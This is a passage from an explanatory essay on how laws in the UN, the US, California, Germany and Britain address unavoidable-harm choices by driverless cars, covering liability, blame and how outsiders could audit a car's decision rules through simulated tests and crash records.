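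The United Nations has a similar standard. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Like the British standard, this requirement doesn't specify how a car should divide unavoidable risk.

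The regulation, number 185, covers buses and lorries as well as cars (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In June, UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month. The regulation itself sets the legal date, and it doesn't bind countries that object or opt out, according to the United Nations (2026) notice to member states.

The United States and China don't belong to the treaty behind that regulation. They helped lead work on a parallel global technical regulation, which the same meeting adopted, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It sets requirements for safety management, documents and testing, but countries have to write it into their own law before it affects any car. The Chinese city of Shenzhen has had its own rules on driverless cars since 2022, but these deal mainly with permits, safety and liability.

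American federal guidance once mentioned the problem. In 2016 NHTSA listed ethical considerations among 15 subjects that companies should cover in a voluntary safety assessment. It wanted companies to work openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users, when developing their methods for resolving conflicts. A year later, NHTSA issued new guidance that cut the list to 12 subjects and dropped ethics. The House of Representatives passed a driverless-car bill in 2017, but it failed in the Senate. That bill and its successors dealt with general safety and how many cars companies could put on the road.

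California's rules are much more detailed, but they too are about general safety. The California DMV announced them in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before a company can offer a commercial service with ordinary cars, it must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and submit a safety case. Under the 2018 rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now restrict a fleet's size, its speed, where it drives or in what weather. The freeway order against Waymo in November was one of these narrower restrictions.

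Police can also send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The California State Assembly points out that the rules specify no penalty for these notices, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

### When the car follows the rule and someone dies

If a car kills someone while acting within the law, compensation and blame are separate questions, and compensation is the easier one. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, who would usually be the taxi company, must compensate anyone the vehicle injures, up to a legal limit, even if nobody was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. In Britain, the insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Shenzhen similarly makes the owner or manager pay first.

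The interests of crash victims and of those who run the cars still conflict, because a rule that is generous to victims makes the cars more expensive to run. Diestel, in *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen*, considers whether existing liability law can balance these interests fairly to be one of the central legal questions.

An American victim who sues the manufacturer usually has a harder task. In many states, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. A company can face a lawsuit whichever rule it chooses, because one person hit by a car that swerves can propose a design that brakes, and five people hit by a car that brakes can propose one that swerves. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* summarises an academic proposal to ask whether a properly functioning automated system would have acted reasonably, instead of comparing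 the system with a reasonable person. That test is useful when a car misses a stop sign, but people disagree about which action is reasonable when every option harms someone.

A clear public rule would help a company defend its choice, though perhaps not completely. American vehicle-safety law lets people sue even when a vehicle met every federal standard. The EU gives manufacturers more protection. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, keeps an exemption for defects that exist because the manufacturer followed a legal requirement. If a law required cars to save the greater number, a manufacturer might owe nothing under the directive to the family of the person the car hit.

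That would be hard to defend unless somebody else paid, because the family would bear a loss for everyone's benefit. A small charge on driving could fund the payments. By the earlier rough estimate, driverless cars would face about 2,100 forced choices a year if they did all of America's driving. Even if each one led to a payment of $10 million, the total would be $21 billion a year, or about two-thirds of a cent per mile. The charge would share the cost of the rule among the people who gain from it, though money doesn't amount to consent.

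Blame should depend on who made the decision. According to the German ethics commission, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable, and that judgment can't simply be turned into a rule for programmers to follow. An engineer who implements a rule that parliament debated and passed has a good defence, one who invented the rule privately has a weaker defence, and a company that hid the rule from regulators has hardly any. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fits this view, since it criminalises giving regulators false safety information or withholding it from them.

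The German statute also gives each party duties that a court can examine. The keeper must maintain the car and provide remote supervision. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the car against hacking and declare formally that it meets the legal requirements. A keeper who let the brakes wear out can't excuse a crash by showing that the car followed a lawful rule.

### What outsiders would need to see

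None of this works well if nobody outside the company can tell which rule its cars follow. A company could at least publish a plain statement of how its cars treat passengers, other road users and uninvolved people, including any weights it uses. But the statement may not describe a learned planner accurately, since engineers may not know what trade-offs the network picked up in training.

An independent laboratory could test the statement by running the company's software through simulated scenes. If the company claims that its cars follow the published rule at least 99% of the time, the laboratory needs enough scenes for a clean result to be convincing:

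0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n must be at least 299

If the software follows the rule in all of 299 randomly chosen scenes, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the claim is true for scenes of that kind. Computers can run that many scenes overnight, so the laboratory could reasonably repeat the test after every major update. The laboratory should keep the scenes secret, or a company could train its software to pass them and drive differently elsewhere.

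Outsiders also need records of real emergencies. German law requires a car's keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration and software version, when the car crashes, nearly crashes or swerves unexpectedly. Authorities may share anonymised data with universities for crash research, and people with a legal claim can request the data they need to pursue it. But the list omits the manoeuvres that the software evaluated and rejected, and the risk it assigned to each. Without those, an investigator who establishes that a car swerved towards a cyclist can't determine whether the software had detected her.

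California comes closer in one respect, because when a police officer reports a violation, the department can request video, the car's distance and speed relative to anything in its path, and the braking and steering commands. An expert could use these to reconstruct much of a forced choice, although the list doesn't include the software's own risk estimates.

The state's routine reports are less useful for this purpose. According to the California State Assembly, companies must report hard braking only for cars with a testing permit, and only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. A company therefore doesn't have to file a braking report if its car brakes hard and misses a child on a 25 mph street. A better report would cover every street and every commercial fleet, and count each time a car raised the risk to one person to lower it for another.

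If companies object that this would reveal trade secrets, a regulator can examine the full records in confidence and publish only the results, such as how many times a car swerved towards someone outside its lane and the software's estimate of the danger avoided. People could also try to exploit a published rule, for instance by stepping out in a group because they expect the car to swerve. A rule that favours braking in lane gives them little to exploit, and pedestrians already know that most drivers will brake for them.
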